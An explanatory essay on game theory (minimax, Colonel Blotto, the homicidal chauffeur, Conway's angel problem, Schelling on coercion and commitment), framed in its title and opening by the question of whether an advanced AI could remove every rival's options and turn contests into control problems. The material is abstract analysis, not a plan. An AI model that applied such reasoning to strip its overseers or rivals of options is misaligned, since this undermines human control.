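# Whether a superior agent can turn adversarial games into control problems by removing opponents' options

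## What separates a game from a control problem

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. One of its oldest results is that a weaker player who acts unpredictably can often limit a stronger player's advantage, because skill is of little use against a choice nobody can foresee. The stronger player can get around this by taking away the weaker player's ability to act. For example, an army that cannot guess which of three bridges the enemy will cross may be able to blow up all three. Nuclear strategists argued for decades over plans of this kind, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now ask whether a sufficiently advanced system could carry one out against every rival at once. The answer depends largely on how playing against an opponent differs from steering something that has no aims of its own.

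### Matching pennies and the limit on skill

In the game of matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then show their coins together. If the coins match, Even keeps both. If they differ, Odd does. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If Odd has a habit, such as favouring heads or switching after every loss, a clever Even will notice and profit from it. But Odd can toss the penny instead of choosing a side. The coins then match half the time whatever Even does, so Even's average gain is zero. Odd would lose nothing by announcing this method in advance.

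A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. The mathematician Émile Borel introduced the idea in the 1920s while studying an extended form of rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann proved the general result, now called the minimax theorem, in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games", 1928). Forgó, in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, counts the theorem among von Neumann's contributions to the foundations of the field.

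The theorem covers any zero-sum game in which two players each have a finite list of options. Let A be the table of one side's winnings, p the probabilities with which that side picks its options, and q the probabilities with which the opponent does. Then there is a single number v such that

max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = v.

On the left, the first player fixes their probabilities and the opponent, who knows them, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the order is reversed. Since the two quantities are equal, a player who uses the right probabilities loses nothing when the opponent learns them. The number v, called the value of the game, is the average result each player can guarantee however well the other plays. In matching pennies it is 0.

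Against an opponent who mixes correctly, a superior agent cannot average more than v, however much intelligence, computing power or insight into character it has. This limit applies to the average, so either side may still win a particular round. It also holds only if the opponent really randomises in the right proportions. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to anyone who always plays paper.

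The ceiling can also be high, and it need not favour the cleverer side. In the discussion under *You can't predict a game of pinball*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong about the limits of intelligence, one commenter considers a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) that can only make moves in the board game Go. It would still lose to an average human who had enough extra stones. The rules and the starting position determine the game's value, and skill only helps a player to reach it.

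The guarantee a player gets from randomising depends above all on the game staying the same. In one version of matching pennies, one player hides a coin and the other guesses which side is up, scoring 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The hider can hold the guesser to an average of 1/2 by choosing the side at random. But if the guesser gains a new move, grabbing the coin, that always scores 1, then even perfect randomising no longer limits the guesser's score.

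### Weather and opponents

In a control problem, a single agent steers a system, and nothing in the system chooses its actions to defeat that agent. Cybernetics, the mid-century science of control, takes its name from the Greek for steersman, and Rindzevičiūtė describes how the field based control on probabilistic prediction. A steersman has to estimate what the current will do, and the current may still wreck the boat, but it does not choose its course in response to the steersman's lapses in attention.

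The physicist Freeman Dyson heard von Neumann speak at Princeton around 1950 and later summarized his ambitions for this sort of problem in two sentences: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, which takes the passage from Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, says that it is Dyson's description of von Neumann's idea and not a direct quotation. The ambition itself is better documented. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), von Neumann listed weather modification as a possible outcome of his research when he applied for funding for the forecasts that his team ran in 1950 on the early computer ENIAC.

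Von Neumann's optimism had a mathematical basis, which Gleick explains in *Chaos*. A complicated system can have points of instability, where a small push has large consequences, as with a ball at the top of a hill. Von Neumann imagined that scientists would compute the motion of the air for the next few days, and a central committee of meteorologists would then send up aircraft to seed clouds or lay smoke screens to push the weather into the desired state. In his plan, these small interventions would have large effects because of the same sensitivity that makes weather hard to forecast.

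In Gleick's account, von Neumann overlooked the possibility that the atmosphere might be unstable at every point and not just at a few. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, stumbled on this behaviour in a computer model in 1961, and a colleague told him, much as von Neumann might have, that he had found a means of weather control. Lorenz disagreed. He thought people could certainly change the weather, but they would never know what it would otherwise have done, and the effect would be like an extra shuffle of a well-shuffled pack. Better instruments may not remove the difficulty. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that there seems to be a fixed horizon beyond which nobody can predict the weather, however small the initial error. More recent work gives von Neumann some support. ThatsMaths describes research on "chaotic control", in which tiny nudges hold a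 toy model of the weather in one regime. A hurricane is far more complex than a toy model, though, and not every control problem can be solved.

The exchange over pinball bears on what it takes to solve a control problem. The essay argues that small errors in the ball's path grow so fast that no intelligence could plan far ahead, which limits how skilled a player can be. Several commenters replied that prediction and control are different tasks. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where its path is predictable, and by one commenter's account they can go for days without losing a ball. Another argued that faster reactions, better predictions and stronger interventions can substitute for one another. For example, the controllers that hold a fusion plasma in place are not very clever, but they react before the plasma can disperse. This seems right as a reply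 to the essay, but it leaves open what would happen if the ball were trying to get past the flippers, as an opponent would.

An opponent can change its behaviour when a controller learns to predict it, whereas a storm can't. Hurricanes go on turning in the same way after meteorologists learn how they turn, so the knowledge stays useful. If Even learns how Odd thinks, Odd can drop the habit or go back to tossing the coin. Small pushes don't work either, because nothing Even does with one penny affects how the other lands. Von Neumann's programme for unstable processes therefore applies to an opponent only where the controller can reach the opponent's means of acting, in this case the penny or the hand that holds it. The opponent, unlike a hurricane, will try to prevent that.

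### Rock-paper-scissors with options removed

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much a stronger side gains by removing each of its opponent's options. The stronger side scores 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. When both players have all three options, the opponent can play each at random a third of the time, and the stronger side then averages 0 whatever it plays. The value of the game is 0, however strong the stronger side is in other respects.

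Now suppose the opponent can no longer throw rock, and both players know it. The stronger side no longer needs paper, since scissors does better against both of the opponent's remaining throws. It therefore throws rock with probability r and scissors with probability 1 − r. Its average payoff is (1 − r) − r, or 1 − 2r, against paper and r against scissors. The opponent will pick whichever throw makes that payoff lower, so the stronger side does best when the two payoffs are equal, at r = 1/3. This guarantees it an average payoff of 1/3.

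The stronger player cannot average more than 1/3 per round against a competent opponent. By throwing paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds, the opponent holds both rock and scissors to that payoff. When both sides play this way, the stronger player wins four rounds in nine, ties four and loses one. Its position has improved a great deal, but it still has to guess what the opponent will throw, and it is sometimes wrong.

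If the opponent loses paper as well, it can only throw scissors. The stronger side can then throw rock every time, without predicting or randomising, and the value is 1. The second removal adds 2/3 to the value, whereas the first added 1/3, so a campaign to remove an opponent's options may yield most of its benefit at the end. A side that stops one option short has made most of the effort but is still playing a game.

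All of this assumes that the stronger side knows what it has removed. Suppose instead that chance destroys one of the opponent's options, each equally likely, and only the opponent learns which. For a single round, the opponent can toss a coin to choose between the two that survive. The stronger side still faces rock, paper and scissors with a probability of one third each, so the value remains 0. It would also remain 0 if chance destroyed two options at random, as long as the stronger side could not tell which one was left. Destroying options without knowing which are gone therefore gives the stronger side no advantage here, at least until the opponent's first throw reveals something about what is left.

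### Destroying an option, pricing it, or being ready for it

Destruction is only one way to change a game. It corresponds to what the economist Thomas Schelling called brute force, which means taking or stopping something directly so that the opponent's decision does not matter.

A stronger side can also leave an option in place and make it too costly to use. If the opponent keeps rock but pays the stronger side a fine of c for each throw of it, the value of the game to the stronger side is c/3 for any fine up to 1. The opponent still throws rock a third of the time, while the stronger side throws paper less often and scissors more. Once the fine reaches 1, the value is 1/3, the opponent does equally well by giving up rock altogether, and a heavier fine adds nothing. In theory, then, a large enough fine has the same effect as destroying the option. But the opponent can still throw rock, and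 may do so if it minds the fine less than the stronger side supposed, or is too desperate to mind it at all. In this respect, fining an option is closer to coercion, Schelling's term for using the threat of harm to make an opponent comply when it could still refuse.

Alternatively, the stronger side can be ready for every option at once. One of the pinball commenters asks why anyone would study psychology to predict an opponent at rock-paper-scissors when the Ishikawa laboratory, which specialises in high-speed robots, can cheat with a fast camera and a mechanical hand. The robot doesn't need to predict the throw because it sees it in time to respond. If a player can do this in a fraction s of rounds and has to guess in the rest, the value of the game is s, so even partial readiness gives a proportional advantage. An army can get the same result without speed by posting enough troops at each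 of the three bridges.

Each method has different requirements. Destruction requires the stronger side to find its target, but if done thoroughly, it may be needed only once. Pricing depends on what the opponent values, which an outsider can misjudge. Readiness requires no knowledge of the opponent's plans or wishes, but because it leaves all of the opponent's options intact, it has to work in every round of the contest.

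### When removal is itself a contest

Removing an opponent's options ends the uncertainty in rock-paper-scissors once a single known option remains, because the rules list every possible throw. Real conflicts have no such list. A state that has destroyed every enemy airfield it knows of may have missed one, or the enemy may turn to a weapon nobody had counted. If the opponent has, or may have, two options left, the stronger side still has to randomize, like a player mixing rock and scissors against someone who can't throw rock, though its odds are better than before.

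Removing an opponent's options may itself be a game in which the stronger side has only a limited advantage. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the opponent keeps its rock in one of ten closed boxes, chosen at random, and the stronger side may smash three of them before the round begins. It will destroy the rock three times in ten on average, whichever boxes it smashes. If both players see the result, the whole contest is worth 1/10 to the stronger side, which is 3/10 of the 1/3 that the round is worth when the opponent has no rock. Removal was supposed to make the opponent's unpredictability irrelevant, but the opponent now uses it to hide the rock instead of the throw.

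A stronger side that can smash all ten boxes or see through their lids doesn't have to guess, so the search is no longer a game. Better guessing could not achieve this. But the opponent can also add boxes. With thirty boxes and the same three blows, the value of the contest falls to 1/30. Whether the stronger side can ever smash them all then depends on whether building a box takes fewer resources than smashing one.

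## Three mathematical games in which enough superiority makes guessing unnecessary

Whether the stronger side can remove all of its opponent's options is a numerical question, and mathematicians have answered it for some more complex games. In the game of Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their forces among several fronts. In the homicidal chauffeur, a fast car chases a nimble pedestrian. In the angel problem, one player tries to trap a piece by deleting the squares it could move to. Each game has a threshold past which the stronger side wins whatever its opponent does, but that threshold is hard to predict from general superiority.

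### Colonel Blotto

Two players each divide a fixed amount of force among n fronts without seeing the other's division. The player with more force on a front wins it, however small the margin, and both want to win as many fronts as they can. Unused force is worth nothing. When the players are evenly matched, a fixed plan fails against an opponent who knows it, because that opponent can abandon the most heavily defended front and win the others by a little. Both players therefore need mixed strategies.

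Borel posed the problem in 1921. The colonel appears in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. In this version, Blotto and an enemy attack hills that can differ in value. Gross and Wagner solved the game for two hills with any budgets, and for three or more hills of equal value when the two sides have equal budgets.

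They also solved it for three hills of unequal value and equal forces. Blotto draws a triangle whose sides are proportional to the values of the hills, inscribes a circle in it, and imagines a hemisphere resting on the circle. He picks a random point on the hemisphere's curved surface and drops it straight down into the triangle. Lines from there to the corners cut the triangle into three, and he divides his force in proportion to the three areas. A point chosen this way is equally likely to land at any distance from a given side, up to the diameter of the circle. Each hill is therefore equally likely to get any amount from nothing up to a maximum, which leaves the enemy no predictably weak hill to attack. If one hill is worth more than the other two together, no such triangle exists, and Blotto sends his whole force to that hill.

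No one solved the case of unequal budgets over many fronts until the economist Brian Roberson did in 2006. Let r be the weaker side's budget as a fraction of the stronger side's, and let all n fronts have the same value. When r is above 2/n, the weaker side wins an average of r/2 of the fronts (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010, *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*).

The reason is fairly simple. The stronger side puts some force on every front, and the amount on each is equally likely to be anything from zero up to 2/n of its budget. The weaker side leaves each front empty with probability 1 − r, and otherwise draws an amount from the same range. It therefore contests a fraction r of the fronts and wins half of those. No cleverer division would help it, because against this defence a unit of force buys the same chance of winning wherever the weaker side sends it. Kovenock and Roberson call the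 weaker side's play "guerrilla warfare". (The hard part of the proof, which the dome handles in the three-hill case, is to show that a player can draw amounts like these for every front and still have them add up to the budget each time.)

If there are ten fronts, a side with half its opponent's budget wins 25% of them on average, and a side with a fifth wins 10%. The stronger side is well ahead in both cases, but it still has to guess, and it loses some fronts it had the force to hold.

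Below 2/n the stronger side starts to guess less. For r between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to his original article, gives the weaker side's share as

2/n − 2/(n²r).

At r = 2/n this equals r/2, so the two formulas agree there. In this range the weaker side can do no better than pick two fronts at random and split its whole force between them at a random point. The stronger side starts to put as much on some fronts as the weaker side has in total. It cannot lose those fronts, because ties at that level go to the stronger side. It does this on any given front with probability 2/(nr) − 1. With ten fronts and r = 0.15, it makes a third of the fronts safe on average, and the weaker side's share is 6.7%. At r = 1/9, it makes eight in ten safe on average, and the share is 2%.

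When the weaker side's budget is between a tenth and a ninth of the stronger side's, the stronger side can make nine of the ten fronts safe and partly defend the last. The weaker side has to guess which front is vulnerable. If its budget is only just above a tenth, it can't challenge two fronts at once, so it puts everything on one and guesses right one time in ten. Its average winnings are a tenth of a front, or 1% of the total. At exactly a tenth, the stronger side can make all ten fronts safe, and the weaker side's share drops from 1% to zero. Roberson and Kvasov (2010), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, describe the game as trivial from this point on. It is then a control problem, because the stronger side could publish its plan in advance and still win every front.

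So a side needs ten times its opponent's force to stop guessing on ten fronts, and a hundred times on a hundred. The range just short of the threshold also seems the hardest to analyse. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) studies the version in which force comes in whole units, such as battalions. If the stronger side has 100 units and there are ten fronts, an opponent with nine or fewer units gets nothing. The paper gives formulas for an opponent with 10 units and for one with 18 or more, but lists the cases from 11 to 17 as unsolved.

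### When the weaker side needs only one front

Although winning a tenth of the fronts is a poor result for a general, it may be enough for a saboteur. Suppose the weaker side succeeds if it wins any front. With ten fronts and a fifth of the stronger side's budget, it can pick one front at random and commit its whole budget there. The stronger side must place a fifth of its own budget on a front to hold it, so it can hold at most five. The weaker side therefore succeeds at least half the time, however the stronger side divides its budget.

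More generally, the stronger side can match the weaker side's whole force on at most k of the n fronts, where k is 1/r rounded down, so this plan succeeds with probability at least 1 − k/n. The table compares the two goals for ten fronts.

| Weaker side's budget, as a fraction of the stronger side's | Average share of fronts won | Chance of winning one front by staking everything on it |
|---|---|---|
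| 1/2 | 25% | at least 80% |
| 1/5 | 10% | at least 50% |
| 3/20 | 6.7% | at least 40% |
| 1/9 | 2% | at least 10% |
| just over 1/10 | 1% | at least 10% |
| 1/10 or less | 0 | 0 |

The threshold is the same for both goals, but the stronger side's gain from getting close to it differs. Under the original rules, a side with nine times its opponent's force loses 2% of the fronts and has little reason to want more force. If losing a single front is a catastrophe, the same side still runs at least a 10% risk of one. A state that has to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons is in this second position.

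The weaker side may also be able to change the threshold by opening more fronts. With 8% of the stronger side's budget, it has no chance on ten fronts. On twenty, the stronger side can match the weaker side's whole force at only twelve, so the same plan works at least 40% of the time. As with the boxes, this helps only if adding fronts takes few resources.

The stronger side has a countermeasure of the same type, which is to cover all the fronts at once. Kovenock and Roberson call this an infrastructure investment, such as a single new weapons system or command centre that serves every battlefield. If such a system halves the resources needed to cover ten fronts, a side needs only five times its opponent's force to make them all safe. It would therefore be more accurate to define the threshold by the resources needed to cover every front than by the ratio of the two forces.

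### Willingness, noise and sight

The basic game assumes that force has no other use, so a side that can cover everything always will. Roberson and Kvasov drop this assumption and let players keep whatever force they don't use. The game is then never trivial, even when one side is vastly stronger, because covering everything against an opponent who seldom attacks is wasteful. The stronger side therefore sometimes commits less force, and the weaker side occasionally wins something.

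The same thing happens in a version of the one-front game that Kovenock and Roberson describe. An attacker wins a prize by breaking any one of n targets, a defender wins a larger prize if they all hold, and both pay for the force they use. If the defender always spent enough to make an attack pointless, the attacker would give up, and the defender would then be tempted to spend less. When the defender's prize is at least n times the attacker's, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker usually doesn't attack. With ten targets and a defender's prize forty times the attacker's, the attacker strikes a quarter of the time, at a single random target, and half of its strikes succeed. A larger prize for the defender makes attacks rarer but never stops them. The defender, the stronger side, could end the guessing but finds it too expensive.

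The rule that the larger force always wins a front matters at least as much. Friedman analysed a noisier game in 1958, in which each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the force there. Neither player has any reason to randomise, and on equal fronts both spread their force evenly. A weaker side with r times its opponent's force wins r/(1 + r) of the fronts on average. With a tenth of its opponent's force, it wins one front in eleven, where the original rules gave it none, and its share stays above zero as long as it has any force. The stronger side therefore has nothing to guess about but still can't be sure of winning, whereas in Colonel Blotto a side strong enough to stop guessing is also certain to win. Real battles have some of this noise, so a commander who relies on the sharp threshold is assuming that even a small advantage in force always wins a front.

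Seeing the opponent's deployment changes the force needed to win more than anything else does. If the stronger side can see the weaker side's deployment before making its own, it can match the weaker side on every front and add a little more, which takes only slightly more force than its opponent has in total. On ten fronts, this knowledge is equivalent to a nearly tenfold advantage in force. The order of moves can also matter in less one-sided ways. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) describes earlier work on a game in which the weaker player may first openly commit force to one front, and the stronger player then decides whether to fight for it.

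Superior force can be much less useful when only the weaker side knows what each front is worth. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives the weaker player this private knowledge. With two fronts, it always helps in the cases the paper solves, but it never puts the weaker player ahead, and a stronger player with more than twice the force takes both fronts regardless. With three fronts, the paper uses a looser game in which players have to stay within budget only on average. If one front is worth ten times as much as each of the others and only the weaker player knows which one, then by the paper's formula a weaker player with half the opponent's force wins about 56% of the total value, compared with 25% if neither player knew.

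### The homicidal chauffeur

In Colonel Blotto the weaker side survives by hiding its choice. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied contests in which nobody hides anything, first at RAND in the early 1950s and later in his book *Differential Games* (1965). In the best known of them, a murderous driver tries to run down a pedestrian on an endless, empty car park. The car is faster but can't turn in a circle of radius smaller than R, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. Both see each other perfectly throughout. The driver wins if the car's centre comes within a distance l of the pedestrian. The game can model a missile chasing a slower, more agile target.

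The pedestrian's best defence is a bullfighter's. Running away in a straight line is useless against a faster car, so the pedestrian waits until the car is close and then steps aside, into the space that the car can't turn tightly enough to reach. The car goes past and has to come round again. Let γ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. Isaacs found that the driver can force a capture from any starting position if

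l/R > √(1 − γ²) + γ arcsin γ − 1,

with the angle in radians. If l/R is smaller than this, the pedestrian can dodge for ever, unless the chase begins with the pedestrian already too close in front of the car to get clear.

Isaacs derived the formula by working backwards from the closest possible miss, in which the car, turning as hard as it can, just fails to touch a pedestrian running directly away from it. Tracing both paths back in time gives a boundary on each side of the car between the positions from which the pedestrian can still slip past and those from which it is too late. If the two boundaries meet in front of the car, they enclose a pocket, and a pedestrian who starts outside it can stay outside and avoid being hit. If they never meet, the driver can always manoeuvre until the pedestrian is in the car's path. When the pedestrian starts beside the car, the driver may first have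 to drive away to get enough room to turn.

If the car's turning radius is 10 metres, it needs a capture radius of 1.28 metres against a pedestrian who runs at half its speed, and 0.31 metres against one who runs at a quarter of its speed. Doubling the car's speed therefore cuts the capture radius it needs to about a quarter, as long as its turning radius stays the same.

On a real road, adding speed would gain the driver almost nothing, even though speed is the one respect in which the car is already superior. For a given grip, a car's tightest turning radius grows with the square of its speed, and when this is put into Isaacs's condition for capture, the car's speed almost cancels out. The capture radius the car needs is then close to u²/(2a), where u is the pedestrian's speed and a is the greatest sideways acceleration the tyres allow. For a pedestrian who runs at 5 metres per second and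 tyres that manage 8 metres per second squared, this is about 1.6 metres, whether the car is doing 50 kilometres an hour or 200. Better tyres or a wider car would help.

Unpredictability doesn't matter on either side of this threshold. Where the pedestrian can escape, they could announce the whole plan, including the exact moment of each sidestep, and the car would still miss. This limit on superiority differs from the one in matching pennies, because even a driver who predicts the pedestrian perfectly may be unable to act on the prediction in time.

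The pursuer has to guess again once its information is out of date. Isaacs also studied a bomber attacking a ship that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The bomber sees the ship perfectly, but its bomb takes time to fall. If the bomb landed at once, it would always hit. If it takes one turn, the ship can choose its direction by tossing a coin, which halves the bomber's chance of a hit. If it takes two, the ship can be in any of three places when the bomb lands. By keeping its direction about 62% of the time and reversing otherwise, the ship ensures that none of the three has a probability above about 38%. The two-turn delay therefore forces the bomber to gamble, even though it has every other advantage. The chauffeur model leaves out such delays, as well as hiding places for the pedestrian and a second car for the driver.

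### The angel problem

The mathematician John Conway devised a game in which one player does nothing but remove the other's options. An angel of power k stands on an endless chessboard and can fly each turn to any square a chess king could reach in k moves on an empty board. After each of the angel's moves, a second player, the devil, deletes one square, which the angel can then fly over but never land on. The devil wins if the angel has nowhere to go, and the angel wins if it survives for ever. Conway offered $100 for a proof that an angel of some power could escape, and $1,000 for a proof that the devil could catch an angel of any power.

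The devil beats an angel of power 1, which moves like a king, by walling it in. It chooses an enormous square with the angel in the middle and first deletes the corners, where the angel could otherwise threaten two walls at once. When the angel comes within five rows of a side, the devil starts deleting squares of the wall in front of it. By the time the angel stands next to the wall, the three squares it could step onto are gone. If the angel then runs along the wall, each step brings one new square within its reach, and the devil deletes that square. Eventually the wall is complete, and the devil can delete the squares inside it.

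This method works only if the angel brings no more than one new square of wall within reach each turn, so it fails against an angel of power 2. That angel can fly over any wall one row thick. Along a wall two rows thick, it can bring four new squares within reach in a single turn, while the devil deletes only one. The devil might still have won another way, because it has unlimited time and can prepare traps far away. It took more than twenty years for anyone to show that no trap would work.

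One of Conway's results suggests why the problem was hard. The devil can catch an angel of any power if the angel always finishes its move further north than it began. The devil picks a band of the board far to the north, thick enough that the angel can't fly over it, and deletes a thin, even scattering of squares in the part the angel might reach. By the time the angel has covered half the distance to the band, the part it might reach is half as wide, so the devil can add the same density again with half as many deletions. The devil repeats this each time the remaining distance halves, and the band is solid when the angel arrives, provided it was far enough away at the start. A more powerful angel requires a more distant band. Because the angel has given up the option of turning back, the devil knows roughly where it will be, and this outweighs any advantage in speed.

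In 2006, four mathematicians proved that an angel with enough power can escape, and their proofs were published the following year. Brian Bowditch proved it for power 4 and Péter Gács for some much larger power. Oddvar Kloster and András Máthé, working separately, proved that power 2 is enough. An angel of power 1 loses, so 2 is the minimum power needed to escape.

Máthé's proof introduces a "nice devil", which never deletes a square that the angel could have moved to on an earlier turn and wins if it confines the angel to a limited region. Máthé shows that if the ordinary devil could catch the angel, the nice devil could confine it, so it is enough to find an angel that escapes the nice devil. His angel uses a familiar method for getting out of mazes. It treats the whole left half of the board as already deleted and runs north along the edge, keeping the edge on its left and following the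 outline of any deleted squares it meets.

The angel escapes because the devil can't lengthen its route faster than the angel travels along it. Roughly, deleting a square beside a straight wall replaces one edge of the wall with three, so each deletion adds at most two edges to the route, while an angel of power 2 covers at least two edges per turn. The devil can slow the angel down with detours, but because the devil is nice, it can't close the route behind the angel. An angel of power 1 would cover too little ground for this argument to work.

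The threshold depends on how fast the devil removes squares compared with how fast the angel reaches new ones, so a faster devil would shift it. An angel of power 2 has 24 squares within reach, so a devil that deleted 24 per turn would win immediately. Even a devil much too slow to catch the angel on an endless board will win on a finite one, because it can eventually delete every square. In that case the angel's power only delays its loss, though a real opponent may want that delay.

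Conway's rules favour the devil because the angel cannot strike back and deleted squares never return. If squares came back after seven turns, even an angel of power 1 would be safe for ever, since it has eight neighbouring squares and at most seven could be missing at once.

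## Schelling on commitment, coercion and brute force

Schelling built his theory of conflict around the difference between brute force, which takes away an opponent's choice, and coercion, which influences it. The devil in Conway's game uses brute force, since it only needs to leave the angel with nowhere to land. Governments usually want more from their enemies, such as a withdrawal, a signature or the location of a hidden arsenal, and an enemy with no options left can't provide any of these. Coercion leaves the opponent free to refuse, so it remains a game however strong the coercer is.

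### Taking something and making someone give it

Schelling contrasts brute force with coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). A strong enough army can seize a town, expel an invader or disarm a garrison, and it has to consider only the enemy's strength, not its wishes. "Forcible action will work against weeds or floods as well as against armies," Schelling writes, and a flood, like a hurricane, presents a control problem. Coercion would be useless against a flood because it requires a victim who has something to lose, understands the demand, and expects to suffer less by complying than by refusing.

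The authorities can use jail as brute force, confining criminals to keep them off the streets. Brute force works only when someone uses it, so they succeed by putting many criminals behind bars. They can also use jail as a threat, to frighten people out of crime. A threat works best when nobody has to carry it out, so in that case they succeed when there are few people to lock up.

Brute force can only achieve what needs no help from the victim. A police officer can knock a man unconscious, but then has to carry him to jail. If the officer instead uses a painful hold that eases as long as the man keeps walking, the man will walk there himself. A state can destroy a weapons factory by force, but to learn from the engineers where the other factories are, it has to leave them able to answer and give them a reason to. Removing all of an opponent's options is therefore useful only to a side that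 wants the opponent to do nothing.

The same attack can be coercion to one person and brute force to another. In 1940, German bombs gave Londoners a reason to panic and flee. For Churchill's government, which did not intend to give in over a few casualties, the bombs were a practical obstacle that disrupted transport and made people late for work.

Opposing armies can block each other, but one side's ability to hurt does little to reduce the other's. A side that is too weak to hold any front may therefore still coerce a much stronger one. In Schelling's account of Algeria, French troops kept trying to turn the war into a contest of strength. They tried to remove their opponent's options by destroying the nationalists or screening them off from their victims. This failed because the nationalists lived too close to their victims and the French had too many places to defend. The French eventually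 resorted to inflicting pain themselves, which also failed.

### Winning by giving up an option

A coercer needs the victim to believe the threat, which is difficult when carrying out the threat would also hurt the coercer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a coercer can deal with this problem by giving up some of its own options. He called this commitment, which means binding oneself to a course of action in a way the opponent can see, to change what the opponent does. Commitment is the reverse of the devil's method because the player removes its own options instead of the opponent's.

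The game of Chicken shows how this can help. Two drivers, Red and Blue, speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The table gives Red's payoff first and Blue's second.

| | Blue swerves | Blue keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Red swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Red keeps going | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Red should keep going if Blue will swerve, and swerve if Blue will keep going. When neither driver can signal and nothing distinguishes them, the natural solution is for each to keep going at random one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. Each driver then averages −0.1 from either option, so neither has a reason to change.

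Suppose Red throws its steering wheel out of the window while Blue is watching. Blue can now swerve and lose 1, or keep going and lose 10. Blue swerves, and Red's payoff rises from −0.1 to 1, although Red can no longer steer. Red hasn't used brute force, because Blue can still choose either option.

The commitment works only if Blue sees it. If Blue doesn't notice and still keeps going one time in ten, Red averages −0.1, as before, but a crash is ten times as likely. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each loses 10.

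Chicken also shows that removing an opponent's options can backfire. In a zero-sum game, a side never does worse because its opponent has fewer options. But in Chicken, which is not zero-sum, if Red secretly cuts Blue's steering cable and Blue discovers it too late to brake, Blue can only keep going, and Red has to swerve. Xenophon, the Greek general and historian, seems to have understood this. He left the enemy a way of escape when he had to charge a hill they held, and he placed his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack.

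### Bridges, tripwires and silence

Xenophon's ravine is one of several historical commitments that Schelling describes in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*. An army that burns the bridge behind it also removes its own means of retreat. An enemy who expected it to withdraw under pressure must now decide whether to attack soldiers who can only fight. In the 1950s, the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where evacuation under fire would have been very difficult. This committed him to defending the island and, in Schelling's view, probably committed the United States to helping him.

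The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin, part of an Allied force of 12,000, served as a tripwire. They had no chance of stopping the Soviet army. Schelling describes what they could do: "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war. The commitment covered the western sectors, where the troops were, but was much vaguer about the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, the Western powers decided that they had no obligation to knock it down. A loophole in a commitment gives the opponent reason to expect that the side that made the commitment will use the loophole.

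A side can also commit itself by cutting off communication. A buyer who sends a final offer and then boards a long flight can't raise it, so a seller who knows about the flight has to accept the offer or lose the sale. The same tactic protects against threats. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack with or without orders, to treat any order to stop as false, and to go on resisting whatever the enemy threatened to bomb. A Swiss order of April 1940 told soldiers to regard any sign of surrender as enemy propaganda. Schelling thinks the main purpose of these orders was discipline and morale. But an invader who believed them would have known that frightening the government was not enough and that it would have to defeat the army by brute force.

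Few governments would bind themselves to certain nuclear war over a city. Schelling's alternative was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a side creates a risk that events will get out of control. Red, for example, could keep the steering wheel but loosen it, so that it might fail when Red tries to swerve at the last moment. If Blue keeps going, Blue gains 1 when the steering holds and loses 10 when it fails. Blue does better to swerve once the chance of failure is above 2/11, or about 18%. A risk just above that gets Red the same result as throwing the wheel away, and may be easier to believe in. The Berlin garrison worked partly in this way, since an attack on it would have started fighting that neither side could be sure of stopping.

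### Why commitment doesn't help in a zero-sum game

In matching pennies, a player who visibly commits to one side of the coin loses every round. If Even glues a penny to the table heads up, Odd shows tails. Even can safely commit to tossing the coin but gains nothing by it, because no commitment in a zero-sum game can raise a player's average payoff above the value of the game.

Red and Blue both want to avoid a crash, and Red's commitment works by making Blue responsible for avoiding it. Coercion also depends on overlapping interests. Schelling argues that if each side's pain were the other's greatest pleasure, they would go on hurting each other. They can bargain when the victim would lose less by complying than by being punished, and the coercer would rather have compliance than inflict the punishment.

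Where interests partly overlap, a weaker side has a second way of limiting a stronger one, which is to be perfectly predictable rather than unpredictable. Schelling's example is a bomb-maker in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who supplies London's anarchists and walks freely past the police. He carries explosives and keeps one hand on the trigger, and the police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. They could use brute force and shoot him from a distance, but he counts on their morals to prevent it. His safety therefore depends on the police choosing not to use an option they have.

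### Whether strength makes threats work

Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop an opponent from doing something, from compellent threats, which are meant to make it do something, such as give up territory. Most scholars think compellence is harder. A state that makes a deterrent threat can wait for the opponent to move, but one that makes a compellent threat may have to start the fighting itself. Giving in to a compellent threat is also humiliating and may invite more demands.

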